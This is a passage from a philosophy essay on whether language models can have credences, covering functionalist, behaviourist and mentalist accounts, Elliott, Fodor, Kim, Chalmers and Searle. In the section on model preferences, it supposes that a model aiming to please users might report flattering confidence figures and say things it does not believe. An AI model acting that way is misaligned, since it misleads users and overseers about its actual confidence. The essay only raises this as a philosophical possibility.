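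Only mentalism treats a credence as something that could have a realiser. For a behaviourist, a credence summarises a person's choices but doesn't cause them, much as a car's average speed summarises its journey but doesn't move the car. Some physical process causes each choice, but no part of that process has to correspond to a credence of 0.8. A behaviourist could even attribute that credence to a version of Block's conversation machine that just stored "accept" or "refuse" for every bet it might be offered.

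Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models must have the mentalist view in mind. Behaviourists would collect evidence of consistent choices, but these researchers collect reports of confidence and count answers. They also hope that a model's confidence will give them some insight into how it processes a question, which a number derived from its choices could not do.

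David Lewis's view is mentalist but keeps the connection between credence and choice. He took credences to be the states posited by our everyday theory of rational action, which he thought closely resembles expected utility theory, and he defined them, like other mental states, by their roles. "Radical Interpretation" (1974) gives two principles for working out what someone believes and wants. The principle of Rationalisation favours credences and desires that make sense of what the person does. The principle of Charity favours credences that would be reasonable given the person's evidence, and desires that make sense for someone who has lived that sort of life. A man who takes an umbrella to work may be confident of rain and want to stay dry, or he may think that umbrellas attract rain and want to get soaked. Both explanations make sense of his behaviour, but Charity favours the first.

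Lewis later added that the same credences should also explain what the person would do after learning something new, and that we should interpret an inner state by what it does in typical members of a population. The second addition allows for people whose credences do not have their usual effects, and it also makes it harder, probably rightly, to infer anyone's credences from their preferences. Dogramaci objects that Lewis's Charity seems to assume too much, and asks why we should describe someone as having perfectly rational credences even if we could.

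### The monk who wants nothing

In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek published an influential argument against all attempts to define credences by preferences. They imagined a Zen monk who is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest and not K2, but who wouldn't bet on it because he is "indifferent among all things". They argued that if such a monk is conceivable, having a credence cannot be a matter of having certain preferences.

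In less exotic cases, people may refuse bets because they dislike risk or think gambling is wrong. Jackson mentions an example from Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg in which someone knows that cockroaches are harmless but would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. If we inferred this person's credences from their behavior, we might conclude that they thought the cockroach was dangerous.

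Eriksson and Hájek concluded that we should take credence as primitive, using the concept without trying to define it in other terms. We have ordinary ways to express credences, such as "I'm almost certain" and "I'm fairly confident", and everyone understands them. Jackson notes that Hájek no longer holds this view. It has some appeal, since few concepts have good definitions and people talked about confidence long before anyone proved a theorem about bets. But it doesn't help much with machines, because if we can say nothing about what makes a state a credence, understanding the ordinary phrases won't settle whether an unfamiliar system has one.

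One could respond that the monk is impossible, since surely even he would prefer an end to suffering to a kick in the shins. Elliott thinks that this misses the point. On any ordinary decision theory, there are also people whose preferences fit more than one set of credences. We would still need to say what makes it true that they have one set rather than another.

Elliott's own answer is functionalist, and appeals to what a credence would do in circumstances that never arise. Take two monks, Zee and Zed, who both want nothing, and suppose that Zee's credence that the mountain is Everest is 0.9 while Zed's is 0.6. More evidence won't reveal the difference, because they will remain indifferent whatever they learn. But suppose each wanted a photograph of Everest, which had a value of 10 to them, and the walk to the viewpoint had a disvalue of 7. The photograph's expected value would be 9 for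 Zee, who would set off, and 6 for Zed, who would stay put.

To show how this could work in general, Elliott describes a robot with two compartments, labelled "bel" and "des". Each can be in many different states, and together they determine what the robot prefers. Sometimes different pairs of states lead to the same preferences, so we can't tell from the robot's current preferences what state either compartment is in. But we can keep "bel" fixed, run through all the settings of "des", and record the resulting preferences. If we do this for every state of "bel", we find that each has its own pattern of preferences, and we can match each state to the set of credences that should produce its pattern. A monk is like a robot whose "des" is set to zero.

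This seems a good reply. Elliott keeps a conceptual tie between credences and preferences, which Eriksson and Hájek thought the monk had ruled out, and the account even implies that such monks are possible. The reply works only because the monk has an inner state that we could combine with different desires, so a behaviourist who considers only people's actual preferences cannot use it.

### Is a credence a belief about probability?

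So far, we have treated the degree as part of the attitude. On this view, someone who is 90% confident of rain and someone who is 20% confident have different attitudes to the proposition that it will rain. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, defend the rival view that credences are beliefs about probability. On their account, the two people have the same attitude, belief, and differ only in what they believe.

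The probability in question is evidential probability, which is how strongly a body of evidence supports something. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to toss a two-headed or a two-tailed coin next. After the first toss, the outcome of the second is fixed. But if you haven't seen how the first toss landed, the evidential probability of heads on the second is still 1/2.

One advantage of a belief-first view of this kind, Lennertz observes, is that it explains why it is irrational to be 75% confident that something is true and also 75% confident that it is false: the two beliefs contradict each other. Another is that it easily accommodates complicated opinions, such as the thought that there is a 50% chance that a parcel has arrived if the postman is twice as likely to be back from holiday as the post office is to have lost the parcel.

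Lennertz is mainly concerned with an objection from Jason Konek, in which Amy is waiting for a parcel. A reliable mathematician has told her that it arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true, and she has no idea whether the claim is true. A perfect reasoner could work out the answer from what Amy knows, so she knows that the evidential probability that the parcel has arrived is either 0 or 1. Yet it seems reasonable for her to be about 50% confident that it has. Lennertz replies that Amy may accept that the probability is 50%, letting this guide what she does, without believing it. This may work, but it explains much of Amy's confidence by its role in guiding action, when belief was supposed to explain it.

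Sturgeon argues in *The Tale of Bella and Creda* that there is a real disagreement here, although functionalists might suspect otherwise because a belief that rain is 90% likely and a 90% confidence in rain could play the same role. Bella has credences by having beliefs about probability, and Creda has beliefs by having high credences. Suppose they share all their beliefs and credences, and are both 0.9 confident of rain. Bella's credence is a belief that the probability of rain is 0.9, so Creda must believe this too. For Creda, that means having a high credence in it, say 0.95, and Bella must share that credence. To do so, she must believe that there is a 0.95 probability that the probability of rain is 0.9. Creda must then believe this as well, and so on without end. Nobody has infinitely many opinions about the weather, so our minds can't work like both Bella's and Creda's.

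For a machine, it could matter whether a number is attached to the sentence "the road is blocked" or is part of a stored sentence about probability. The rest of this section follows the more traditional view, on which the degree belongs to the attitude, because that view requires less of a simple machine.

### What a credence has to do

If credences have a functional role, guiding action is only part of it. David Christensen pointed out in 2001 that confidence affects us in ways that have little to do with weighing costs and benefits. Someone may do well at a party because they are confident that people will like them, and an athlete may perform badly because they expect to fail. In the opening essay of *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (Clarke and Staffel, 2022), Clarke adds that people hedge what they say more when their credence is lower, as in "maybe the cat is on the mat". Most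 of these effects look optional, since an athlete whose doubts never affected their performance would still have doubts. Three parts of the role are harder to treat as optional.

A credence in a proposition should respond to evidence. It should go up when its owner learns something more likely if the proposition is true than if it is false, and it should move further when the evidence is stronger.

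A credence should also fit with its owner's other credences. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.7 that it won't, and would bet accordingly. They would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, and so lose 40 cents whatever the weather. Ramsey used a similar argument to show that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. Real credences are not perfectly coherent, but each should have some tendency to change when a related one does.

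Finally, a credence should combine with its owner's desires to guide their actions. Elliott thinks this is the most important part of the role, and illustrates the idea with a toy model in which the link with preferences is worth 3 points, a second role 2 points and a third role 1 point. A state needs at least 4 points to count as a credence, so it qualifies only if it has the link with preferences and at least one of the other two roles. If the second role is responding to evidence, a state that responded perfectly to evidence but never affected any preference would not be a credence.

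One of Elliott's two reasons for putting preferences first is the case of a child who has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet but behaves as if there is one. We say that the child is confident that there is a werewolf, so we go by the behaviour and not the evidence. But this is a single lapse by a child whose opinions normally respond to evidence. In the monk's case, the link to preferences has no actual effect, and we still attribute credences to him. Neither example shows what we should say about a system that lacks the link to evidence or the link to preferences altogether.

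The other reason is that preferences explain why we can measure credences with numbers. We can say that Sally's credence is 2/3, rather than just fairly high, by pointing to where the ticket falls on her scale of preferences. Elliott has not seen anyone develop an explanation of the numbers that relies on evidence instead.

### A robot at a junction

A delivery robot reaches a junction and must decide whether to go straight on or take a detour. It stores the number 0.1 for "the road is blocked". Its sensor reports a block with probability 0.9 if there is one and with probability 0.1 if there isn't. In 100 situations like this, we would expect ten blocked roads, which produce nine reports of a block, and 90 clear roads, which also produce nine. Half of the 18 reports are correct, so when the sensor reports a block, the robot should raise its number from 0.1 to 0.5, and it does.

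Its other numbers change to match. Its figure for "the road is clear" falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If the direct route gives it an 80% chance of arriving on time when the road is clear and no chance when the road is blocked, its figure for arriving on time by that route falls from 0.72 to 0.4.

Going straight on carries a penalty of 10 if the road is blocked and none if it is clear, while the detour always carries a penalty of 3. The robot multiplies 10 by its number for a blocked road, compares the result with 3, and picks the route with the lower figure. The last two rows of the table show what happens if we interfere with the robot.

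| Situation | Number for "blocked" | Expected cost of going straight on | Cost of the detour | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | Goes straight on |
| After the report | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | Takes the detour |
| After the report, if the detour costs more | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | Goes straight on |
| After the report, if an engineer resets the number | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | Goes straight on |

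A much simpler robot could follow the rule "take the detour if the sensor reports a block" and behave identically in the first two rows. But changing the cost of the detour would not change its behavior, and it would have no number for the engineer to reset. In the first robot, one state plays all three parts of the role, though on a very small scale. It responds to evidence, affects the other numbers and combines with the costs to determine what the robot does. Whether the costs amount to desires, or whether real desires would have to be felt, is a further question.

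### The same number without a decision

If we remove the part of the robot that compares costs, along with the costs themselves, we are left with a forecasting program that takes in sensor reports and prints "0.5". It stores the same number for the same reason, and its other forecasts still change to match. Does it still have a credence?

Someone who defines credences by actual preferences has to deny that the program has a credence, and Elliott's toy model gives the same answer. We can't defend the program as we defended the monk, by pointing out that its number would guide action if we put the missing part back. The monk already has everything he needs to act on a desire if he comes to have one, but the program would need a new component, and almost anything could guide action with the help of a new component. If we connected a thermometer to a machine that treated 50 degrees as a 50% chance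 of a blocked road, the thermometer's reading would determine whether the machine took a detour, but we wouldn't say that the thermometer had been half-confident of a blocked road all along.

Perhaps the program is more like an injured person. On the final version of Elliott's account, as on Lewis's, whether a state is a credence depends on what it does in a typical, well-functioning member of a kind. If the program counts as a damaged robot, its number may still be a credence. But an engineer could write the same program from scratch, and that copy would not be a damaged member of any kind. It is hard to believe that only one of two identical programs is confident of something.

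A better case for the program starts with Elliott's point about measurement. A report of a block is nine times as likely if the road is blocked as if it is clear, so it should multiply the odds of a block by nine. The odds must also be even when the program treats "blocked" and "clear" alike. Suppose we don't know what the program's inner states stand for, but we see one such report move it from state A to state B, and a second, independent one move it from B to state C. We also see that it treats "blocked" and "clear" alike in B. If it updates correctly, A must stand for odds of 1:9, B for 1:1 and C for 9:1, or probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. We have found these numbers without mentioning preferences. We did assume that the program responds correctly to evidence, just as we assumed that Sally chooses correctly when we measured her credences.

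Evidence and coherence can sometimes give a state a definite strength on their own, so the disagreement about the program is over whether a credence must also be ready to guide action. Most philosophers who discuss credences, from Ramsey onwards, have thought that it must, or at least that guiding action is central to what credences are for. If they are right, the program has an estimate but no credence. Otherwise, a spreadsheet that applies the same rule to the same reports has a credence too, which many people will find absurd.

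However, anyone who finds it absurd should also hesitate about the robot, because the robot's program differs only by a rule that compares two numbers. It would be surprising if that were the whole difference between having an opinion and not having one. The robot resembles Block's machine, which satisfied a toy theory of pain with artificial skin and a recording of "Ouch". A person's confidence that a road is blocked can affect what they say, what they look out for, which other plans they change and how they react if they turn out to be wrong. A machine whose state was connected to other opinions and goals in as many ways would have a much stronger claim to a credence than a robot that can only choose between two roads.

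## Can functionalism and computationalism be held for credences alone?

Responding to evidence, fitting with other credences and guiding action are all things that a state does, and none of them is obviously a feeling. Credences therefore look like good candidates for functionalism even if pains are not. Someone who accepts functionalism and computationalism for credences alone might reason as Keeling and Street do:

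1. When researchers say that a language model has a credence, they mean that it is in the same kind of mental state as a person who has that credence.
2. Neural tissue realises a person's credences, whereas digital hardware would have to realise a model's.
3. So what the researchers say can be true only if credences are multiply realisable.
4. The simplest way to allow for this is to hold that credences are functional states, and that the functional states in question are computational.
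5. Nobody who accepts this about credences has to accept it about mental states in general.
6. So one can consistently say that models have credences and deny that they could have phenomenal states.

This argument does not show that any model has a credence, because multiple realisability is necessary but not sufficient for the researchers' claims to be true.

The last two steps are easy to defend if the combination only has to be consistent. As Piccinini notes, both theses come in stronger and weaker versions. A functionalist can hold that all mental states are functional, that only some are, or that they are functional in every respect except how they feel. Computationalism varies with how much of the brain's functional organisation is taken to be computational. The strong versions entail the weak ones, but not the other way round. Similarly, it is consistent to say that chess can be played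 with bottle tops, because all that matters is how the pieces stand and move, but that whisky can't be made from them. The combination would fail if nothing could have a credence without also having experiences, but that would take a separate argument.

It is harder to say whether the restriction is principled. A restriction is ad hoc if the only reason for it is to avoid an unwelcome result, and many people would like to discuss a chatbot's confidence without having to consider whether it feels pain. Keeling and Street answer this charge in a footnote by citing precedent. Putnam's 1967 theory covered all mental states, but Fodor's 1975 theory applied computationalism only to propositional attitudes. This shows that nobody invented the restriction to suit language models, but whether it is right depends on Fodor's reasons.

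### Fodor's restriction

Fodor explained the theory further in a 1980 paper, which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. According to Fodor, to think that Marvin is melancholy, a person must stand in some relation to a mental representation with that content. Psychologists can then distinguish mental states by the content of the representation or by the person's relation to it. Thinking that Marvin is melancholy differs in content from thinking that Sam is, and differs in relation from hoping or doubting that Marvin is. We could add credences to this scheme by having a separate relation for each degree of confidence. Fodor also holds that mental processes are computational, which means that they respond only to the form of representations (roughly, their shape) and not to their meaning or truth.

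A toothache doesn't fit this scheme. Unless pain represents damage to the body, as some philosophers think, it is not a relation to a proposition, so it has no content for a computation to operate on. The theory was meant to explain how one thought can lead sensibly to another, and a pain is not a step in a train of thought. Closer To Truth, a website about science and philosophy, calls Fodor's attitude to experience a "principled abstention". Fodor also had a reason to doubt that functionalism could cover feelings, since he and Block had suggested in 1972 that two states might play the same role but feel different.

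But Fodor's division of mental states differs somewhat from Keeling and Street's. His theory covers hopes and desires as well as credences, and it excludes some states that have little to do with feeling, such as knowing and seeing. People can know only what is true and see only what is there, so both states depend on how the world is, and a process that responds only to the form of representations has no access to that.

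Fodor illustrates this with a program by Terry Winograd that followed instructions to move blocks and answered questions about them. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had arranged the machine's memory to hold the data that real ones would have supplied. Fodor calls the machine "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot" and remarks that all its beliefs are false. He may not have been entirely serious, but his theory lets him discuss what a machine believes without asking whether it feels anything.

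### Kim and Chalmers on thought and feeling

Fodor's precedent mainly concerns computationalism. Jaegwon Kim's work and Chalmers's early work are closer precedents for functionalism. Their way of dividing the mind is common among philosophers. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, says that the hardest challenge for functionalism comes from qualia, the felt qualities that distinguish pain or the look of red from states like belief.

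Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, starts from a problem about causation. Suppose that every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause, and that events do not normally have two separate causes that would each have been enough. Then there seems to be nothing left for a separate mental state to cause. Kim's solution is to show that the mental state is not separate. We first define it by its causes and effects, then find the physical state that has them in a particular kind of creature. If neural state N plays the role of being 80% confident of rain in humans, then Sally's being 80% confident this morning is just her being in N, and her confidence makes her take an umbrella because N does.

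Kim thinks we can probably define beliefs and other cognitive states in this way, but not qualia. Kim's argument needs only the possibility of people like Block's twins, who see colours differently but are functionally equivalent. It does not require the possibility of zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically just like us but have no consciousness.

The problem with this view is that qualia seem unable to cause anything. Kim reduces the problem by arguing that the similarities and differences between qualia are functional, even though the qualia themselves are not. A driver who stops at a red light has to be able to tell red from green, but it doesn't matter how red looks. Kim therefore treats everything in colour experience that helps to guide behaviour as functional, but not how the colours look.

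Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, distinguishes two concepts of mind. A state is mental in the psychological sense because of its role in producing behaviour, and in the phenomenal sense because of how it feels. Pain falls under both concepts, and Chalmers sees little point in arguing about which is essential to it. To find out whether a concept is mainly psychological, he asks whether something could be an instance of it without any particular feeling. The concept of learning passes this test, because an animal has learned something if its behaviour has adapted in the right way, but the concept of sensation does not.

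Belief is a more complicated case, but Chalmers leans towards a psychological account. His example is his own belief that Don Bradman was the greatest cricketer of all time, which he thinks he would still have had even if it had come with a very different experience. Freud could also talk about unconscious beliefs and desires without contradicting himself, which suggests that he thought of them in terms of what they do.

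Someone might still insist that a being with no conscious life has only "pseudobeliefs". Chalmers does not decide whether this is right, because he finds it plausible that pseudobeliefs could explain most of what beliefs explain. Keeling and Street cannot leave the question open, because if credences require some kind of experience and language models have none, then the models have at best what they call "schmedences", and researchers are wrong to attribute credences to them.

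Chalmers's view also gives little assurance that machines cannot suffer. He denies that we can define experience by its role, but partly because of the argument about replacing neurons, he thinks any system with the right organisation would have experiences like ours. He could therefore accept the restricted thesis about what credences are and still expect a suitable machine to feel pain. The restricted thesis only prevents us from using claims about a machine's credences to infer that it could feel pain.

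### Would the arguments cover pain as well?

Putnam's main example of a functional state was pain, and Chalmers points out that Lewis and David Armstrong, another early functionalist, meant their theory to cover every mental concept. This suggests a dilemma for the restricted thesis. If the arguments for functionalism are good, they seem to show that pain is functional too, so there is no reason to stop at credences. If they are bad, there is no reason to accept functionalism about credences either.

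We can avoid the dilemma if the arguments are better for credences than for pain, and they seem to be. Suppose that different neural states realise pain in octopuses and in people. What their pains have in common might be a role, but another obvious candidate is that they both hurt. Now suppose that an octopus and a person are both 80% confident that there is a crab under a rock. These two states probably don't have a feeling in common, since, as Ramsey observed, we often feel nothing about the things we are surest of. They share a content, but a hope that there is a crab under the rock would share it too. A common role best explains why both are states of confidence, and of the same degree.

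Putnam also argued that we recognise states such as thirst by an animal's behaviour, and that similar behaviour is better evidence of similar organisation than of similar chemistry. But we can know that we are in pain without observing our own behaviour. We can often tell how confident we are this way too, though our behaviour can then prove us wrong. If a man says he is sure the ice will hold and refuses to step on it, we begin to doubt that he is sure. If he says he has a headache and carries on working cheerfully, we may suspect him of lying, but we would not normally think he was honestly mistaken about whether his head hurts.

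Putnam's third argument is that identifying one thing with another gets rid of pointless questions. Once we accept that light is electromagnetic radiation, we don't have to ask why the radiation always comes with light. In the same way, if pain is a functional state, we don't have to ask why that state always comes with pain. Chalmers thinks this question remains, because even if we knew exactly how an injury leads to wincing and complaining, we could still sensibly ask why any of it hurts.

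Suppose, however, that someone has a state that gets stronger with evidence of rain, fits with their other opinions, and makes them take an umbrella when they want to stay dry. It would be odd to ask why this state also comes with confidence that it will rain, because being in such a state seems to be all there is to having that confidence.

A few critics think the doubts about pain should extend to belief. *The computational model of the mind and philosophical functionalism* argues that functionalism is questionable for phenomenal states and, by analogy, dubious for the other mental states we can introspect. An article in The New Atlantis criticizes Chalmers for conceding too much to science by counting attention and the deliberate control of behaviour among the "easy" problems. This objection has some force, because we seem to experience paying attention and acting deliberately. It is less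 convincing for credences, because we have a great many and are not thinking about most of them at any given time.

### What if the contrast is an illusion?

These replies all rely on a contrast between what a state does and how it feels, and some philosophers reject the contrast. Kim cites Daniel Dennett and Georges Rey for the view that qualia do not exist. On this kind of view, which philosophers now usually call illusionism, people judge that their pains have a special inner quality, and we have to explain the judgement, but there is no such quality. *Function and Phenomenology* instead proposes that experiences exist but are identical to certain functions that carry information and control behaviour. If so, anyone who asks why experience accompanies those functions has wrongly assumed that the two are distinct.

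Chalmers replies that we are surer of conscious experience than of anything else. He concedes that he cannot prove anything is left to explain once we have explained what our mental states do. He reports informal surveys in which people who think something is left outnumber those who don't by two or three to one, but popularity is weak evidence on a question like this.

The restricted thesis does not depend on who is right about experience. If illusionists are right, or if experiences are functions, then functionalism is true of the whole mind, and someone who accepted it only for credences has claimed less than they could have, but nothing false. They would be mistaken only if they had also denied that functionalism could be true of pain. So it is safer to leave open whether machines could have experiences than to combine the restricted thesis with a denial that they could.

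### Multiple realisability without functionalism

Keeling and Street say only that functionalism and computationalism are the simplest way to make credences multiply realisable, which leaves room for other ways. For example, one could say that being 80% confident of rain is being in a certain neural state *or* a certain state of a chip. Putnam considered a similar move on behalf of identity theorists, who could define "the octopus's state or the human's state" as a single physical state, and dismissed it as ad hoc. But nothing prevents us from adding the temperature of a rock to the list. We need a reason to include the neural state and the chip's state but not the rock's, and the natural reason is that the first two do the same job.

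Dualists could instead say that confidence is a non-physical property that both brains and suitable chips can have. (Putnam pointed out that functionalism is compatible with dualism, because a body together with a soul could be a probabilistic automaton.) But if these dualists are not functionalists about credences, they still need to explain what makes a chip suitable.

Credences in different systems might share a structure rather than a role, as a spiral staircase and a snail's shell share a shape despite differing in material and function. But it is hard to see what structure could make a state an 80% confidence in rain unless it included the state's relations to evidence, to other credences and to action, and a structure that included those relations would just be the role.

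Functionalism about credences therefore seems hard to avoid, even though multiple realisability does not strictly entail it. Computationalism is easier to do without, since functionalists who do not accept it can still attribute credences to machines.

Multiple realisability also makes it less informative to say that people and models have the same kind of state. Kim argues that if pain has many different realisers, it lacks the causal unity that we expect of a natural kind. Each instance of pain has the causal powers of its own realiser, and if two realisers had the same powers, we would have no reason to count them as different. The same would be true of credences. A person's confidence and a model's might both respond to evidence and guide answers but differ in how long they last and what distorts them. We may therefore learn little about a model's overconfidence from psychologists' findings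 about human overconfidence, even if the model really is confident.

In *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, Block objects to a picture of reduction that Kim and Chalmers share with Lewis and Armstrong, on which we define a mental state by its role and then look for whatever plays that role. Block thinks this neglects the state's ground, meaning the more basic facts that make it the case that someone is in the state. For credences, we could ask whether Sally is 80% confident of rain because *something* in her plays the role, or because of the particular neural state that does. If the neural state itself matters, a chip that played the same role might not be enough. A functionalist can answer that nobody has said what a credence would lose if a chip replaced the neural state and did everything it did, whereas it is much easier to say what a pain might lose.

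### Undemanding states

Keeling and Street, with Alex Grzankowski and Henry Shevlin, later defended a broader view that they call modest inflationism in *Deflating Deflationism*. They start from the fact that people readily talk about what chatbots believe and want, and they take this as evidence, though not proof, of what our concepts cover. The way people use the word "plant" helps biologists decide which natural kind it picks out, even if biologists then conclude that kelp is not a plant. People can also be plainly wrong, as when they are fooled by a very simple chatbot such as Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA.

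Most of the paper responds to two ways of debunking such talk. One is to argue that if a model does well on a problem but fails on a slightly different version, it probably never had the ability it seemed to have. Keeling and colleagues reply that such failures may have other explanations. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may have received the word as three tokens rather than ten letters. People make strange mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they often say "two", although Noah built the Ark.

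The other way is to explain what a model says by how it was trained. Keeling and colleagues think this works better as an argument against attributing experience to models than against attributing reasoning to them. Developers train models on text in which people describe their feelings, which plausibly explains why models can produce such descriptions without having feelings. But a model trained on text full of logical arguments may get better at predicting that text by learning to reason, so its training does not show that we can explain what it says without reasoning. Confidence seems to resemble both cases. Keeling and Street set aside what models report about their own confidence, because models could have learned to imitate these reports as they learned to imitate reports of feelings. But tracking how likely things are could also help a model predict text, so training might produce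 real credences as well as imitated reports.

Modest inflationism allows us to attribute mental states that can be understood in undemanding terms. On one account, based on Fodor's work, to believe that it is raining is to have an inner state that means that it is raining and has the usual causes and effects of that belief. Keeling and colleagues urge more caution about consciousness, which many theorists think requires emotional sensitivity, self-awareness and a high degree of integration. They say that rational deliberation, imaginative creativity and moral agency may also be more demanding. Their distinction between less and more demanding states therefore differs from the distinction between role and feeling, since moral agency is not a feeling. Credences might also be more demanding than beliefs, because a state that has to fit with a system's other credences and combine with its goals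 requires the system to be fairly well integrated.

In another version of the paper's abstract, Keeling and colleagues also defend a practical form of the view, on which people may treat models as having minds when this is useful and the benefits outweigh risks such as emotional dependency. This could be good advice even if no model had any beliefs.

The view faces a difficulty about what "belief" means when we apply it to a model. Keeling and colleagues claim only that Fodor's account of human belief is plausible, not that it is correct. If the account is false, they need a reason to count a state that satisfies it as a belief. They could define "belief" as a state that satisfies the account, but then it would be trivial that a model with such a state has beliefs. They answer that the account picks out a real and genuinely mental kind of state, which they call F-belief, even if human belief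 involves something more.

This seems to conflict with Keeling and Street's earlier point that researchers who attribute credences to models mean the same kind of state that people have, not merely a similar one. An F-belief looks rather like a schmedence. The two papers are compatible, however, if human beliefs are F-beliefs with extra features, because people and models would then both have F-beliefs. A person who is 80% confident of rain may feel uneasy about tomorrow's picnic, and a model may feel nothing, but both could be 80% confident in the F-belief sense.

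There is room to dispute which features are extra. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, and Keeling and colleagues note that on a sufficiently detailed account, this discomfort is part of what belief is. If that account were right, a system that never felt such discomfort might have no beliefs, and a similar account of credences would undermine the restricted thesis.

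## Do credences depend on desires, experience or meaning?

Credences might require more than discomfort at contrary evidence. They combine with desires to guide action, and they respond to evidence, much of which reaches people through conscious perception. They are also about things, and some philosophers think that nothing can be about anything without some link to consciousness or to the world outside the system. Each of these connections could be a problem for the restricted thesis. Someone who accepts it may also be committed to a theory of desire, or may find that a machine without experience cannot have credences.

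### Desires and evidence

Consider a toy theory in Lewis's style. Dark clouds cause confidence that it will rain, a recent soaking causes a desire to stay dry, and the two states together cause people to take an umbrella. If we put *c* for the confidence and *d* for the desire, we get:

∃c ∃d (dark clouds cause c & a soaking causes d & c and d together cause umbrella-taking)

One formula defines both confidence and a desire, just as one formula defines both pain and worry in Block's toy theory, so anyone who defines confidence this way has also defined a desire functionally.

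A richer theory would have the same feature. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein quote two definitions from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, neither of which can be applied without the other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true.

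We also can't easily identify a machine's credences before considering its desires. Researchers can train a program called a probe to predict from a language model's internal activity whether the sentence it is processing is true. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could succeed even if the model had no beliefs, as long as it tended to want true things more strongly than false ones. Similarly, a fan's hopes would predict results quite well if their team nearly always won, even though hopes are not beliefs. To tell which kind of state the probe has found, we have to know how that state combines with others to produce behaviour.

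One response is to extend the thesis to all propositional attitudes, as Fodor did with computationalism. This is tidy, but it loses some of the appeal of restricting the thesis to credences. Goldstein and Levinstein note that, on one important view, whether someone can be harmed depends on whether they have desires that can be satisfied or frustrated, although they allow that consciousness may be needed too. Under the extended thesis, anyone discussing a chatbot's confidence would therefore also have to ask whether it can be wronged. Desires are also a less promising case for functionalism than credences, because thirst and longing seem to involve feeling in a way that being 80% confident of rain does not.

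Another response is to use thinner notions of preference and evidence. A preference could be any state that ranks outcomes and combines with credences to select an action, and evidence could be any input that carries information about whether a proposition is true. Human desires and perceptions meet these descriptions, whatever else is true of them, so the definition of credence still covers people. It also fits the fact that information can affect us without our being able to report it. In the early 1970s, James Lackner and Merrill Garrett played different speech into each of their subjects' ears and told them to attend to one ear. The subjects could say little about what they had heard in the other ear, but it influenced how they understood ambiguous sentences in the attended one. This is not conclusive, because they may have experienced the other voice and immediately forgotten it. Thin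 notions are also easy to satisfy. The delivery robot's list of penalties would count as its preferences, and critics will say that a state which combines only with preferences of this kind is a schmedence.

A third possibility is to let the definition mention states that are not themselves functional. A smoke alarm is defined by what it does, but smoke is not a functional kind. Similarly, we could define a credence in rain as a state that experiences of rain strengthen and that a felt desire to stay dry turns into action, without defining experiences or felt desires. This keeps the thesis restricted to credences. But if a system could not have experiences, nothing would count as its evidence, and if it could not feel desires, its supposed credences would have nothing to combine with to produce action. The restricted thesis could then be true without supporting the claim that an unfeeling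 machine is confident of something.

Thin notions therefore seem the best choice for a defender of the thesis, but they require the system to have reasonably definite preferences, and it is not clear that language models do. Murray Shanahan and others have raised doubts because slight changes to a prompt can change a model's behaviour so much that it is hard to see its outputs as means to a single goal. Goldstein and Levinstein take this more seriously than the objection that models lack bodies. Lacking a body is probably not a problem, since, as they say, we would have no trouble attributing beliefs and desires to a person who could act only by typing.

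Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that the one playing chess really wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another is writing. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the outputs, and the model sometimes says things it does not believe. Both replies would make credences harder to measure. If each conversation produces a separate agent, the same model might have one credence about Fincher in this conversation and a different one in the next. If the model's goal is to please the user, we should be suspicious of any confidence it reports, because it may have chosen the figure to please us.

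### Must a credence be potentially conscious?

Even if we can define credences without mentioning felt desires or experiences, a state might have to be connected with consciousness to be about anything. Searle defended a view of this kind in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). According to his connection principle, an unconscious state can be about something only if it could become conscious. On this view, a being that could never be conscious could not have states that are about anything, and so could not have credences.

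Searle's argument starts from the fact that we always think of things in some particular way, which he calls an aspectual shape. The evening star and the morning star are both the planet Venus. If Sally does not know this, she may be 90% confident that the evening star is a planet and only 20% confident that the morning star is. When she is asleep, neither credence is conscious. What makes it the case that the higher one is about the evening star rather than the morning star? Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, reconstructs the argument in more steps than this, but it goes roughly as follows:

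1. Some unconscious states really are about things, since we use them to explain what people do.
2. Anything that really is about something is about it under an aspect.
3. An unconscious state is nothing more than a state of the brain, and neurons have no aspects.
4. So an unconscious state can get its aspect only from the conscious state it would be if it became conscious.
5. So it must be capable of becoming conscious.

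If "capable" only means that the state is conscious in some possible world, the condition is too weak, because even an amoeba may meet it. Kriegel suggests instead that becoming conscious must be consistent with the laws of psychology. On this reading, someone who accepts the connection principle can still leave open whether a machine has credences, if they also leave open whether it could be conscious. They cannot say that it has credences but that its nature rules out experience.

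The third step is the weakest. Functionalists can say that Sally's two credences differ in what they do. If a friend tells her that last night's evening star showed a disc through his telescope, the higher credence will rise and the lower one will not. She has these dispositions even while she is asleep. Functionalists can accept that nothing in a single neuron corresponds to the difference, because they never claimed otherwise.

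Searle would reply that relations like these still do not settle what a belief is about. In an example he borrows from W. V. Quine, someone unconsciously believes that there are rabbits in England. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so the person's brain has the same causal relations to both. Searle concludes that those relations cannot make it a belief about rabbits.

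Kriegel observes that Searle does not explain how even a conscious thought comes to be about rabbits rather than their parts. If some subtle natural relation between the brain and rabbits explains it, unconscious states could presumably have that relation too. Otherwise, the explanation lies outside the natural world, and Searle's opponents have no reason to accept it. This objection seems fair, though it does not tell us what the subtle relation is.

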